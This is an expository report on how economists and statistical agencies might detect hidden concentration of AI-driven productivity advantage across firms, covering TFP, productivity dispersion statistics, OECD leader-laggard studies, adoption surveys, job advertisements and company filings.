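# Measuring hidden concentration of AI-driven advantage across firms and sectors

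## What counts as AI-driven advantage and how it can stay hidden

Firms in the same industry often perform very differently, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one more possible reason that is hard to separate from the others. If two firms make the same product, one may be 25% more productive and also a keen user of AI. Before crediting AI with the lead, a statistician would need to know what the 25% measures, how the firms differ in equipment, prices, software, staff and management, which AI each firm has, and what each does with it. The statistician would also need to know how the leading firm would have done with its rival's AI, which is the hardest to find out because no survey can collect it.

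AI-driven advantage is the part of a firm's performance lead that would disappear if it had only the AI its rivals have. "AI" here means the model, the data and software connected to it, and how much staff rely on it. So if two firms can buy the same model but only one has built it into its work, the resulting lead still counts as AI-driven.

### What goes into a productivity lead

Productivity is the amount of output a firm gets from its inputs. Labour productivity divides output, or value added (output minus purchased materials and services), by the number of workers or hours. It is easy to compute and easy to misread, because a firm with more machinery per worker will score higher even if it has no better way of doing things. Economists therefore also compute total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. With output Y, capital K and labour L,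 a common form is

TFP = Y / (K^a × L^b)

where a is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and b is the same for labour. Typical values are about one third and two thirds.

To apply this to the example with invented numbers, suppose the 25% is a gap in sales per hour, neither firm buys materials, and the leader has 30% more capital per hour. The extra capital accounts for a factor of 1.3^(1/3), or about 1.09, which leaves a TFP gap of about 14.5%. Suppose also that the leader charges 5% more for an identical product, perhaps because it has few competitors nearby. Statisticians seldom observe quantities, so they work from sales. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) explains that productivity computed from sales (revenue productivity) mixes efficiency with the prices a firm can charge. Removing the 5% price difference leaves a lead in actual efficiency of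 about 9%.

TFP is a residual, which Syverson calls "a measure of our ignorance", so that 9% combines any effect of AI with the effects of every other input missing from the data. One such input is intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, data, training and redesigned processes. Another is management quality, meaning how well a firm monitors its work, sets targets, improves processes and handles staff. Researchers usually score it by interviewing managers about their practices. The leading firm may have been well run for twenty years before it bought any AI, and good managers are plausibly more likely to buy AI early.

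AI and good management may also raise each other's return, which economists call complementarity. Suppose the lagging firm's efficiency is 100, and that good management alone would raise it to 104, AI alone to 101, and both together to 109, the leader's level. Without AI, the leader would fall to 104, so its AI-driven advantage is 5 points. Without good management, it would fall to 101, a loss of 8 points. The two losses add up to 13 points, more than the 9-point lead, because 4 points of the lead exist only when the firm has both AI and good management, so both losses include them. There is therefore no single way to divide the lead between AI and management, but we can still calculate how much the leader would lose without its AI.

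A 25% gap is modest by ordinary standards. In the average US manufacturing industry in 2021, plants at the 75th percentile were about 2.6 times as productive per hour as those at the 25th, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The ratio was already above 2 in 1987, so a wide gap alone is not a sign of AI.

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms make most of a market's sales. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), adds up the squares of all market shares in per cent, so four equal firms give 2,500 and a monopoly gives 10,000. Capability concentration means that a few firms have AI abilities that others cannot buy or build. Either can exist without the other. A town's only cement works can dominate its market without any AI, and firms with exclusive AI could have small market shares for years while they learn how to use it.

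### Having AI, using it heavily, gaining from it, holding it alone

Castellacci (2026) argues in *From the firm- to the application-level* that researchers often describe firms as adopting AI, using it, investing in it or innovating with it interchangeably, and rarely state which of these their data record. These distinctions matter here because a firm can have AI without using it much, use it heavily without gaining, and gain without holding anything its rivals lack.

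Having AI is the weakest condition. It is usually measured by the adoption rate, the share of firms that report any use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, puts the rate at 18% of US firms around the turn of 2026, or 32% when larger employers get more weight. A bank that has rebuilt its credit checks around AI and a bakery whose owner uses a chatbot to write advertisements each count as one adopter. Allen (2026) therefore notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, published by the US Federal Reserve, that it is hard to tell from adoption rates alone whether the gains go mainly to the largest firms or help smaller ones compete.

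A firm's AI intensity is how much it uses AI. One measure is the number of output tokens, the word fragments that a model generates, per active user. Firms with access to the same models differ widely on this measure. OpenAI reports in *Enterprise signals* that in June 2026 the top tenth of its business customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical customers. OpenAI calls the top tenth "frontier firms", a term that could be mistaken to mean productivity leaders, the most productive firms in an industry. A firm can use AI heavily and still perform poorly, for example if its staff generate long reports that nobody reads.

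A firm gains from AI when it does better than it would have done without AI. Among large listed US companies, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that deeper adoption does not uniformly go with higher revenue per employee. Adopters may still have gained, since some firms may turn to AI because they are struggling. Firms that use AI lightly may also gain, since OpenAI acknowledges that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one worth little.

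Capability concentration requires that some firms have AI that others cannot get. The obvious case is a model that its developer keeps for itself. Castellacci describes a less obvious one at the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which bought an AI assistant that SAP, a software company, also offers to KPMG's competitors. KPMG connected it to an archive that includes 200,000 pages on its past software migrations. Rivals can buy the assistant but not the archive, so a record of which firms bought which models would not show what only KPMG has. Whether this amounts to capability concentration depends on what rivals have in their own files. Other large consultancies that have done such work for decades could probably build something close, while a new entrant could not.

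How long a lead lasts also depends on its source. A firm that gains alone only because its rivals are slow will lose its lead as they catch up, but a firm that alone holds something they cannot get may keep it.

### How the advantage stays hidden

Sometimes the data show a gap between firms but not its cause, because nobody recorded the firms' use of AI. The US national accounts have no direct line item for AI, according to *Research Spotlights*, a digest of papers from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts. Surveys provide some of the missing information. But AI is often built into other software, and Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, points out that workers may not know they are using it. Others knowingly use AI without telling their employer, which is known as "shadow AI". Allen doubts that shadow AI still explains much of the disagreement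 between surveys, since executives themselves now report high rates of adoption.

Usage records held by AI suppliers (telemetry) are more exact, but each supplier has records only for its own customers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations. It had to class any listed company it could not match to an account as a non-adopter, although the company might have been using a competitor's product. Such errors put hidden users in the comparison group, which tends to shrink the measured difference between users and non-users. A hidden user's lead still appears in its TFP, but nothing in the data links that lead to AI.

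In other cases the gain is missing from the firm's figures because it has not reached output yet. If a firm moves 10 of its 100 employees from their normal work to cleaning up data and redesigning processes around AI, all 100 still count as labour input but only 90 produce anything for sale. Recorded labour productivity drops by 10% while the firm builds a valuable asset. Accountants treat most such work as a running cost, so the asset usually does not appear in the accounts. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) summarises the theory of this "productivity J-curve", which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues set out in 2021. Measured productivity falls at first, then rises once the new processes and skills are in place. During the dip, a productivity ranking will place some future leaders among the laggards. Goldschlag cites evidence of the pattern among US manufacturers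 that use AI.

A firm's gain from AI can also show up in someone else's accounts. If competition forces the firm to pass its savings on as lower prices, its sales stay flat and its customers benefit. One paper in BEA's digest finds that industries that use AI more intensively charge their purchasers lower prices. This is a correlation, but it fits Syverson's report that more efficient producers generally tend to charge less, so comparisons based on sales understate their lead. Fees to the AI supplier similarly move part of the gain from the user's value added to the supplier's.

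Advantage is hardest to see when it comes from AI that a firm uses internally and never sells. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as deploying AI systems within the companies that develop them. Such a system has no price or customers, and no outside supplier counts its use. An adoption survey counts its owner as just another firm that uses AI. Outsiders can find faults in a released product and complain about them, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal deployment removes this check entirely.

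Developers also have a commercial reason to stay quiet, because information that would let outsiders measure a lead can also help rivals close it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. Better surveys can find unrecorded software and better accounting can find delayed gains, but outsiders depend mainly on disclosure to learn about a system that only its developer can describe.

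### Who wants the answer, and why the cause matters

Statistical agencies are the most immediate users of these measurements. Arora (2026), the director of BEA, says they are trying to measure AI's effect on work, productivity and the economy; where and how much people use AI; and how much producing AI adds to output. This list does not explicitly include how the gains divide among firms. But OECD's *Fostering an inclusive digital transformation as AI spreads among firms* warns that concentrated adoption could widen the gap between leading and lagging firms. Central bankers are also interested because productivity growth affects how fast an economy can expand without inflation. Jefferson (2026) discussed productivity puzzles at the Federal Reserve in November 2026 in *Speech by Vice Chair Jefferson on new technology, old questions*.

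For competition authorities and AI regulators, the cause of a lead matters more than its size, because each cause calls for a different response. Goldschlag worries that without better measurement, policymakers will choose the wrong response.

If the lagging firm has weak management, it can buy the same AI at the same price but will get little from it. The same happened with earlier information technology, according to Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* US firms invested more in that technology and earned higher returns, and management practices explained most of their advantage. Advice and training for managers would help more than a subsidy for AI software, which would mostly pay for licences that go unused.

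If the firm is competently run and has only been late to adopt AI, help with adoption makes more sense. OECD's *The adoption of artificial intelligence in firms* examines measures such as staff training, qualification frameworks, public data and public institutions that spread digital technology. All of these depend on the firm being able to get AI as good as the leader's.

Where it cannot, the matter belongs to competition policy or safety policy, which may conflict. A competition authority will usually want rivals to have access, while a safety regulator may think the capability too dangerous to spread and prefer oversight of the few firms that hold it. On the oversight side, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of their internal models, partly out of concern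 that such models could concentrate power inside the companies.

Misjudging why a firm leads does harm either way. A competition case against a firm whose lead comes from good management would punish practices that others ought to copy, while years of coaching for managers would do little for firms that cannot buy what the leader has. Waiting does fairly little harm when rivals are merely slow, but could do much more when they are shut out. Statistics on productivity gaps also arrive late. The BLS figures on differences between manufacturing plants, which the bureau updated in September 2024, stop at 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

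## Measuring the productivity gap between firms

The figures that stop at 2021 come from the Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP), an experimental series that BLS compiles with the US Census Bureau. Productivity dispersion is the spread of productivity among firms or plants in one industry. If AI were making a few manufacturers much more productive than the rest, DiSP would probably not show it, although it is the official series where one would hope to see it. The series' lateness is only part of the reason.

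### From a plant's sales to a percentile gap

The productivity data cover individual plants, not firms, and come mostly from the Annual Survey of Manufactures, a sample survey. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2022) describe the calculation in *Dispersion in Dispersion*. Labour productivity is a plant's output divided by its total hours worked. To calculate output, statisticians take the value of the plant's shipments, add any increase in its stocks of finished and half-finished goods, subtract the cost of goods it merely resold, and divide the result by a price index for the industry. Plants report hours only for production workers, so the statisticians estimate everyone else's hours with the help of a household survey.

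Suppose one plant, after these adjustments, produces $10 million of output in 50,000 hours, or $200 an hour, while another plant in the industry produces $77 an hour. The natural logarithms of these hourly figures are 5.30 and 4.34, a difference of about 0.95. Raising e to the power 0.95 gives the ratio between the two plants, 2.6 to 1. Logarithms are convenient because a gap of 0.95 means the same ratio at any level of productivity. The statisticians then subtract the industry's average logarithm for that year, say 5.0, which puts the two plants at +0.30 and −0.66. The gap between them stays the same, but industries with very different averages are now on one scale.

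For TFP the calculation subtracts four inputs instead of one:

ln TFP = ln Q − a_K ln K − a_L ln L − a_M ln M − a_E ln E

Here Q is output, K capital, L hours, M materials and E energy, and each a is that input's share of total costs in the industry. Capital includes buildings and equipment but not software, training, or an AI system that headquarters buys for all its plants. The plants benefit from that system, but its cost is not counted among their inputs, so their measured TFP is slightly too high.

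The last step is to rank the plants in each industry and take the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles, the interquartile range. BLS averages this range over 86 manufacturing industries. One version weights every plant equally, and the other gives larger plants more weight.

| Average interquartile range, in logarithms | 1987 | 2021 | 2021 as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, plants count equally | 0.850 | 0.954 | 2.6 to 1 |
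| Labour productivity, weighted by hours | 0.754 | 0.937 | 2.6 to 1 |
| TFP, plants count equally | 0.462 | 0.532 | 1.7 to 1 |
| TFP, weighted by inputs | 0.457 | 0.489 | 1.6 to 1 |

All four measures rose, but not smoothly. The unweighted gap in labour productivity fell from 0.995 in 2018 to 0.853 in 2019, then rose to 0.957 in 2020. The 2019 fall was larger than the net rise since 1987. A new five-year panel of plants entered the survey that year, which may explain the fall. BLS warns against reading much into short-term changes, because plants rotate in and out of the sample. Gaps within individual industries fluctuate even more. In beverages, the plant at the 75th percentile had 2.6 times the TFP of the plant at the 25th percentile in 1999, 3.3 times in 2000 and 1.8 times in 2021.

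The interquartile range also excludes the top quarter of plants, where a handful of runaway firms would appear, so Cunningham and colleagues measured the gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles as well. For TFP, this gap was wider than the interquartile range, although it spans only about a fifth as many plants. It grew by about 0.40 between 1997 and 2016, while the interquartile range grew by about 0.10. They found no upward trend at the bottom of the distribution. The most productive plants were therefore already pulling away from the merely good ones for two decades before generative AI, and any effect of AI would add to that trend. Differences in size, age and location leave most of the spread between plants unexplained.

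The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* now includes this upper range. Its manufacturing tables still end in 2021, and its retail tables, which come every five years, end in 2017. The newest release, in September 2025, added retail but no later year for manufacturing, probably because of a change of survey. According to the Census Bureau's *Annual Survey of Manufactures* (2023), that survey ended with survey year 2021, and a new one that merges seven business surveys took over its questions from survey year 2023. Even without such a change, the data for one year are complete only around the middle of the second year after it, by the timetable that Cunningham and colleagues give. The series does not cover software, finance or consulting.

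*National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025) measures productivity as sales per hour and finds that the gap between the least productive stores and those in the middle widened from 1987 to 2017. When stores are weighted by employment, however, the spread in the middle of the distribution narrowed, which is consistent with a growing share of activity taking place in chain stores of similar productivity. A narrowing gap is poor evidence that advantage is spreading, because a few chains can take over an industry and make its stores more similar in productivity.

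### Sales against physical output

Dividing by an industry price index removes inflation. It does not remove the difference between what two plants charge in the same year, so DiSP measures revenue productivity. Physical productivity, which counts tonnes or boxes instead of dollars, is what people usually have in mind when they talk of efficiency. Apart from a constant, the two differ by the plant's own price:

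ln revenue productivity = ln physical productivity + ln price

Few surveys collect both prices and quantities. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied industries with data on both for each producer. Producers with high physical productivity tended to charge less, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Earlier research had found that firms with higher revenue productivity were more likely to survive. The paper showed that this research had mixed up the effects of low costs and strong demand, which can work against each other, and so had understated how much each affects survival.

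An AI gain could disappear entirely this way in the standard model used in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)* (Rotemberg and White, 2021), where every firm sets its price at a fixed percentage above its cost. Suppose that AI makes one firm 5% more efficient, and that each 1% cut in its price raises the volume it sells by about 4%. Its unit cost and price both fall by a factor of 1.05, so volume rises by about 22% and revenue by about 16%. The firm also needs about 16% more inputs to produce the extra volume, so its revenue per unit of input is unchanged. Revenue productivity differs between firms in this model only where something distorts what they pay for inputs, such as more expensive credit.

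In practice, firms seldom pass on all of a cost saving, so part of the gain would normally appear in DiSP and the rest in the firm's growth. AI that makes a product more appealing has the opposite effect on the figures, because the firm can charge more for the same quantity and the higher price counts as productivity.

### Blank answers and cleaned records

Plants leave questions blank, and the Census Bureau fills in, or imputes, the missing values. *Imputation in U.S. manufacturing data and its implications for productivity dispersion* reports that 79% of plant records in the 2002 manufacturing census, and 73% in 2007, had an imputed value for at least one variable used to calculate TFP. The bureau mostly used averages, which make plants look more typical than they are. When the researchers instead drew the missing values from the answers of similar plants, measured TFP dispersion rose in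 90% of industries in 2002 and 84% in 2007. Cunningham and colleagues kept the imputed records in their calculations and left the correction for later work.

The bureau also edits answers that look wrong. Rotemberg and White compared what plants originally reported in 2002, 2007 and 2012 with the final files, and found that around 80% of plants had at least one altered value. The cleaning halved the standard deviation of revenue productivity and reduced the interquartile range by almost as much. Many of the corrections must be right. For instance, a plant that answers in dollars when the form asks for thousands of dollars appears a thousand times too big. Yet some of the most extreme values are ones that a professional analyst had checked and confirmed. When Rotemberg and White dropped the extremes, as academics usually do, they were about twice as likely to drop a confirmed value. A plant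 that AI had made exceptionally productive could be dropped in the same way.

They do not know whether cleaning brings the figures closer to the truth, and its effect grew over the three censuses. Part of the long rise in dispersion may therefore come from a change in the quality of the answers. Bils, Klenow and Ruane have argued that measurement error in US manufacturing is increasing. But Cunningham and colleagues point to research that finds the same rise in labour productivity dispersion in administrative records, which do not depend on the survey. The rise is probably real, though reporting it to three decimal places overstates how precisely its size is known.

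### Leaders and the rest across countries

DiSP covers plants in one country and does not follow the leaders as a group. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016), then economists at the OECD, followed leading firms as a group, and their work is the source of most talk about "the best versus the rest". They found that labour productivity at the leading manufacturers grew by 2.8% a year, a rate that compounds to almost a third in a decade, while it grew slowly at other firms.

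*The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) uses Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts, for 24 OECD countries from 1997 to 2014, and includes only firms that averaged more than 20 employees. It measures labour productivity as value added per employee, adjusted for price differences between countries. The leaders are the most productive 5% of firms worldwide in each broad industry, or about 80 companies in a typical industry and 400 to 500 in one like retail. The paper calls these firms the global frontier, which has a different meaning from OpenAI's "frontier firms".

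Differences in equipment explained almost none of the growing gap, so it was mostly a gap in revenue-based TFP. Estimated markups, the margin of price over cost, had risen among leaders in services, but subtracting each firm's markup removed less than a third of the divergence. The gap grew most in information and communication services. In that sector, and especially in data services, the top 2% also pulled away from the rest of the top tenth, much as the 99th percentile did among US plants.

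The researchers redraw the list of leaders each year so that new firms can enter and declining ones drop out. "Growth at the frontier" is therefore not the growth of a fixed set of firms. Each year's top 5% will include some firms that were lucky or had unusual accounts, so the measured lead is always somewhat too large, but this alone would not make it grow. Andrews and colleagues also found that leaders were keeping their places for longer than before, which is hard to reconcile with a growing role for luck.

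Coverage is a more serious weakness. Orbis includes few small firms, and its US data cover almost entirely listed companies. The leading firms are probably in the data, but the other US firms in it are not a representative sample of American firms. The industry categories are also very broad, so part of the gap in wholesale trade, for example, may be a gap between different kinds of business. The OECD has since reissued the study in a volume on ten years of its productivity forum. The data in the 2019 version end in 2014, so they can serve as a baseline for measuring AI's effects but not as evidence of them.

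### Why a gap widens

Andrews and colleagues favour slower diffusion as an explanation. In most growth theory, laggards should grow faster than leaders because they have more to copy. The researchers estimated that firms' progress in catching up with the leaders slowed markedly over the period. The reissued version of the OECD's *The best versus the rest* suggests that the newest technologies need know-how that is hard to write down and costly investments alongside them. If that is right, the same would be expected of AI, perhaps more so, and a gap that AI opens could stay open even though every firm can buy the same model.

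Market power would also widen the gap, either because top firms charge higher prices or because protected firms have little reason to adopt anything new. The estimate for markups limits how much higher prices can explain, but the effect of protection is harder to rule out. The gap grew much more where governments had done least to open markets to competition. By the OECD's rough calculation, it might have grown by up to 50% less on average if retail and professional services had been reformed at the pace of telecommunications. But weak competition also slows diffusion, so this finding cannot separate market power from slow diffusion as explanations.

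In the third, more optimistic account, which the economists Gort and Klepper suggested in 1982, a new technology first attracts many entrants, who try different things. Most fail and some succeed, so the productivity gap between firms widens. Then the failures close, the survivors expand and the industry's average productivity rises. Foster, Grim, Haltiwanger and Wolf (2021), as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, found this sequence in US data, where a burst of entry after a surge of innovation was followed by a rise in productivity dispersion and then by faster productivity growth. On this view, a widening gap in the early years of AI would be a good sign, because faster productivity growth would follow.

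The OECD evidence suggests the opposite, since productivity growth was weaker in the industries where the gap had grown most. Cunningham and colleagues find mixed results in DiSP. Before the recession of 2007–09, rising dispersion in labour productivity went with faster growth in high-tech industries, both at the time and afterwards, while in other industries it was followed by slower growth. After the recession, the positive link in high-tech industries disappeared for labour productivity and turned negative for TFP. These correlations do not establish whether experiments caused the earlier pattern.

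Entry is probably the best early clue to why a gap is widening. A gap that widens while many new firms enter fits the experimental account. If the same leaders stay on top and few firms enter, slower diffusion or market power is more likely. Neither pattern identifies the technology involved. TFP dispersion also tends to rise with unemployment. The unweighted interquartile range reached its highest value, 0.576, in 2008, after rising 0.051 in one year. The effect of an AI boom during a recession would therefore be hard to identify from these figures. Cunningham and colleagues also list management practices and the mix of workers among the unmeasured inputs that could explain the spread.

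### What a 5% gain from AI would do to the figures

Suppose that the logarithm of TFP within an industry follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.39. The interquartile range is then 0.526, close to the 0.532 that BLS reports for 2021. Now let some plants adopt AI that raises their TFP by 0.05, or about 5%. The new variance is

0.39² + 0.05² × p(1 − p) + 2 × 0.05 × C

where p is the share of plants that adopt and C is the covariance between a plant's earlier TFP and adoption. C is zero if adoption is random. If the adopters are exactly the top tenth, C is 0.068 and the variance goes from 0.152 to 0.159.

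| Plants that gain 0.05 | Change in standard deviation | Change in interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| A random 10% | +0.1% | +0.0004 |
| The top 10% | +2.3% | none |
| The bottom 10% | −2.2% | none |
| The top half | +5.2% | +0.05 |

When the top tenth of plants adopt AI and pull 5% further ahead, the most widely quoted measure of dispersion, the interquartile range, does not change. The plants at the 25th and 75th percentiles are the same ones, and they are as productive as before. The range also stays the same if AI helps only the weakest tenth, so a flat series is no evidence against either a widening or a narrowing of the gap.

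The published figures also move for other reasons. From 1987 to 2021, the average interquartile range for TFP rose or fell by about 0.02 in a typical year, and by about 0.008 in the version that gives larger plants more weight. A random tenth of plants would have to gain about 46% from AI, instead of 5%, to move the range by 0.02. Only the last case in the table produces a change clearly larger than this usual variation, and that change is about the size of the 2008 jump, which the recession presumably caused.

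The standard deviation rises by 2.3% when the top tenth adopt. But a change of 0.02 in the interquartile range is about 4% of its level, and the standard deviation is unlikely to be any steadier because it is more sensitive to outliers. Data cleaning also cuts the standard deviation in half. The 99th percentile would rise by the full 0.05, which makes the upper range look more promising, but the gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles was already growing by about 0.02 a year up to 2016. The whole effect of AI would therefore look like two or three more years of the old trend. Assuming a normal distribution also makes the upper range look more useful than it is, because the real upper tail is longer and a few extreme plants can shift it.

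The 5% gain is only an assumption, and a larger one would be easier to detect. The main obstacle, though, is that a measure of spread doesn't show which plants adopted AI. With that information, if 1,000 of 10,000 plants had adopted at random, the adopters' average lead would be 0.05 with a standard error of 0.013, which is easy to detect. If the adopters were instead the most productive tenth, the same comparison would give a lead of 0.81, of which 0.76 existed before any of them used AI.

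## Observing how much AI firms use

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not requires a record of which firms use it, and preferably of how much. The four main kinds of record are statistical agencies' surveys of businesses, central banks' surveys of executives, researchers' searches of job advertisements and company filings for signs of AI, and AI suppliers' logs of customer activity. Estimates of the share of firms using AI differ widely. Around the turn of 2026, the Census Bureau put it at 18% of US firms, while a survey of executives in four countries put it at 69%.

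### The official survey

The Census Bureau's figure comes from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees, split into six groups. Each group gets a short questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year, and the groups are staggered so that new results appear every two weeks. From November 2025 to February 2026, the bureau included a longer set of questions about AI, and about 117,000 businesses responded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses their answers.

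The 18% is the share of firms that use AI, counting each firm equally regardless of size. Weighting firms by employment gives 32%, which is the share of employees whose firm uses AI. The 18% is the right figure for estimating how many firms might be falling behind, and the 32% for estimating how much of the workforce AI could affect.

The additional questions covered more than whether a firm used AI. Among the firms that did, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Staff used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, staff use AI for work although the firm reports no use in any function. Presumably many respondents do not count an employee drafting letters with a chatbot as the firm using AI.

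Only about 10% of the businesses replied. Weighting can correct for differences in size and industry between the businesses that replied and those that didn't, but not for differences in their interest in AI. If AI users were twice as likely to reply as similar non-users, a measured rate of 18% would mean a true rate of about 10%. If they were half as likely, the true rate would be about 31%. Nothing in the published results points to a bias of either size, but one is possible with a 10% response rate.

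The number of functions is the survey's closest measure of AI intensity. Firms that use AI more broadly also report better commercial performance, but a firm that is doing well has more money and time to try new tools, so the correlation does not show that AI helped. In the UK, however, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, found that AI users and non-users had almost the same distribution of labour productivity in 2023, although firms with higher management scores were more likely to adopt AI. Only about 10% of the UK firms used AI then, and a comparison of users with non-users could easily miss a productivity lead among a few heavy users.

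Poquiz and Nguyen find a growing gap in AI adoption between large and small UK firms. Between 2023 and 2025, the adoption rate of large firms rose from less than 20% to 44%, while that of small firms reached only 26%.

### Why executives report so much more

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys. In the US and the UK, recruiters phone each executive to confirm their position, and respondents are not paid, because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors. The average AI adoption rate was 69%, and NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) gives a range from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US.

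The 18% and 78% figures are both for the US, so differences between countries can't explain the gap. Several other US figures for roughly the same months fall in between.

| How the question reached US firms, late 2025 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Official survey, use "in producing goods or services" (wording until October) | 10% |
| Official survey, use in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
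| Official survey, staff use AI for work tasks, weighted by employment | 41% |
| Executive survey, large language models only, weighted by employment | 54% |
| Executive survey, any of seven kinds of AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

Allen considers firm size the most important explanation. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but only 38% of the firms in the US executive survey do. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and 27% of that sample. Larger firms use AI more, so the two samples should give different rates.

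But most of the difference must come from something other than firm size. Weighting the Census figure by employment gives large firms their full influence, yet raises it by only 14 points, out of a difference of 60. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, only 37% reported using AI in spring 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

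Wording is the best candidate, because the Census Bureau has in effect tested it. In November 2025 it stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about use in "any of its business functions". The measured rate rose almost at once from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). By Allen's figures, the rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, presumably because manufacturers had been using AI in their offices and not on the factory floor. The old wording therefore exaggerated the gap between those two industries, at least in relative terms. Because the wording changed, the series can't be used directly to measure growth from 2025 to 2026.

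The executives, meanwhile, chose from a list of seven categories, including text generation, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and a firm that ticked any of them counted as an AI user. A list reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. It may also include things they would not have called AI, so a factory with a few welding robots and no other AI might have been counted in the 78%.

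European statisticians also use a list, which has eight technologies. In European countries, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed's economists applied the European pattern to the old US question and predicted that 34% of US firms would report some use of AI, or 45% if they started from the October 2025 figure. Those predictions are two to nearly three times the 17% that the Census Bureau found with its new wording. Raising the employment-weighted 32% in the same proportion would give 64% to 85%, a range that includes the executives' 78%. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests a list could account for most of the gap between the Census Bureau's and the executives' figures that firm size does not explain.

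A German survey that gave firms a list of AI applications also found high use. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports on the questionnaire, which researchers posted to chief executives in mid-2026. Firms used an average of 2.2 of the six categories listed, and 67.3% of respondents used AI daily or several times a week. Large firms are over-represented in this sample too, and the researchers advise caution about the pooled results.

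The person who answers also matters. About 10–11% of Census respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI. Even if all of their firms did, the rate would be no higher than about 29%, so these responses cannot explain the difference. Executives know more, but Allen suspects that they now feel some pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency. Separating these influences properly would require asking the same firms both questions.

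For detecting AI-driven advantage, the 69% adoption rate may be less useful than how little executives used AI and how little effect they reported. They used it themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 89% reported that it had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. Unlike the UK study, Yotzov and colleagues also found higher adoption among firms that were already more productive. If this pattern is general, part of the adopters' lead predates AI.

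### Job advertisements

Researchers can also infer AI use from records that firms create for other reasons, such as online job advertisements, which cover many firms over many years. They search the text for skills such as machine learning and calculate the share of a firm's vacancies that ask for at least one. If 20 of a firm's 1,000 vacancies require such a skill, the firm scores 2%.

This works for firms that build AI, since they have to hire specialists. But a law firm that buys a chatbot licence for every lawyer keeps advertising for lawyers, so it scores zero. The score can also rise without any increase in AI use. If the firm with 1,000 vacancies cuts them to 500 but still wants 20 specialists, its score doubles to 4%.

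Job advertisements are probably a worse guide to which firms use AI now that good ready-made models let a firm become a heavy user without hiring anyone. They may still be a reasonable guide to which firms develop their own AI, which is closer to what a regulator worried about capability concentration wants to know. Economists have used the share of jobs that involve AI to study whether sales are becoming more concentrated.

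### Company filings

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* takes most of its search terms from a study of skills in job vacancies but applies them to annual reports. Listed US companies must file these reports, called 10-Ks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main reason to trust them more than press releases is that the law forbids materially false statements in them.

The researchers extracted every paragraph that contained one of their terms and gave them to a language model, GPT-5-mini, with instructions to score each company from 1 to 5 for each year. A score of 1 means there is no evidence of current use, a 2 means the company is exploring AI, and a 3 means it has built AI into particular products or processes. A 4 requires AI in full production and an explicit expectation of financial results, and a 5 means AI is central to the company's strategy. In 2024 Fiserv, a payments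 company, got a 3 for using AI in customer service and fraud prevention, and Meta got a 5. The researchers checked the results by hand and refined the instructions.

By this measure, 21% of S&P 500 companies scored 4 or 5 in 2025, up from 5% in 2022, and two-thirds of them were technology companies. Average scores by industry had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's survey and 0.87 with 2025 payments data from Ramp, a corporate card provider. So the scores rank industries sensibly, but neither comparison shows whether they correctly rank companies within the same industry, which a search for AI-driven advantage depends on.

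Individual companies' scores give reason for doubt. Best Buy scored 3, 2, 1 and 3 from 2022 to 2025. Chipotle reached 4 in 2018, then scored 1 every year from 2020 to 2024. These companies may have dropped AI projects, but it seems at least as likely that they changed what they chose to write. Apple scored 1 in all ten years. The researchers see this as a sign that Apple lags behind its peers, but a score of 1 is supposed to mean no evidence of any current use, which is hard to believe of a company whose phones have relied on machine learning for years.

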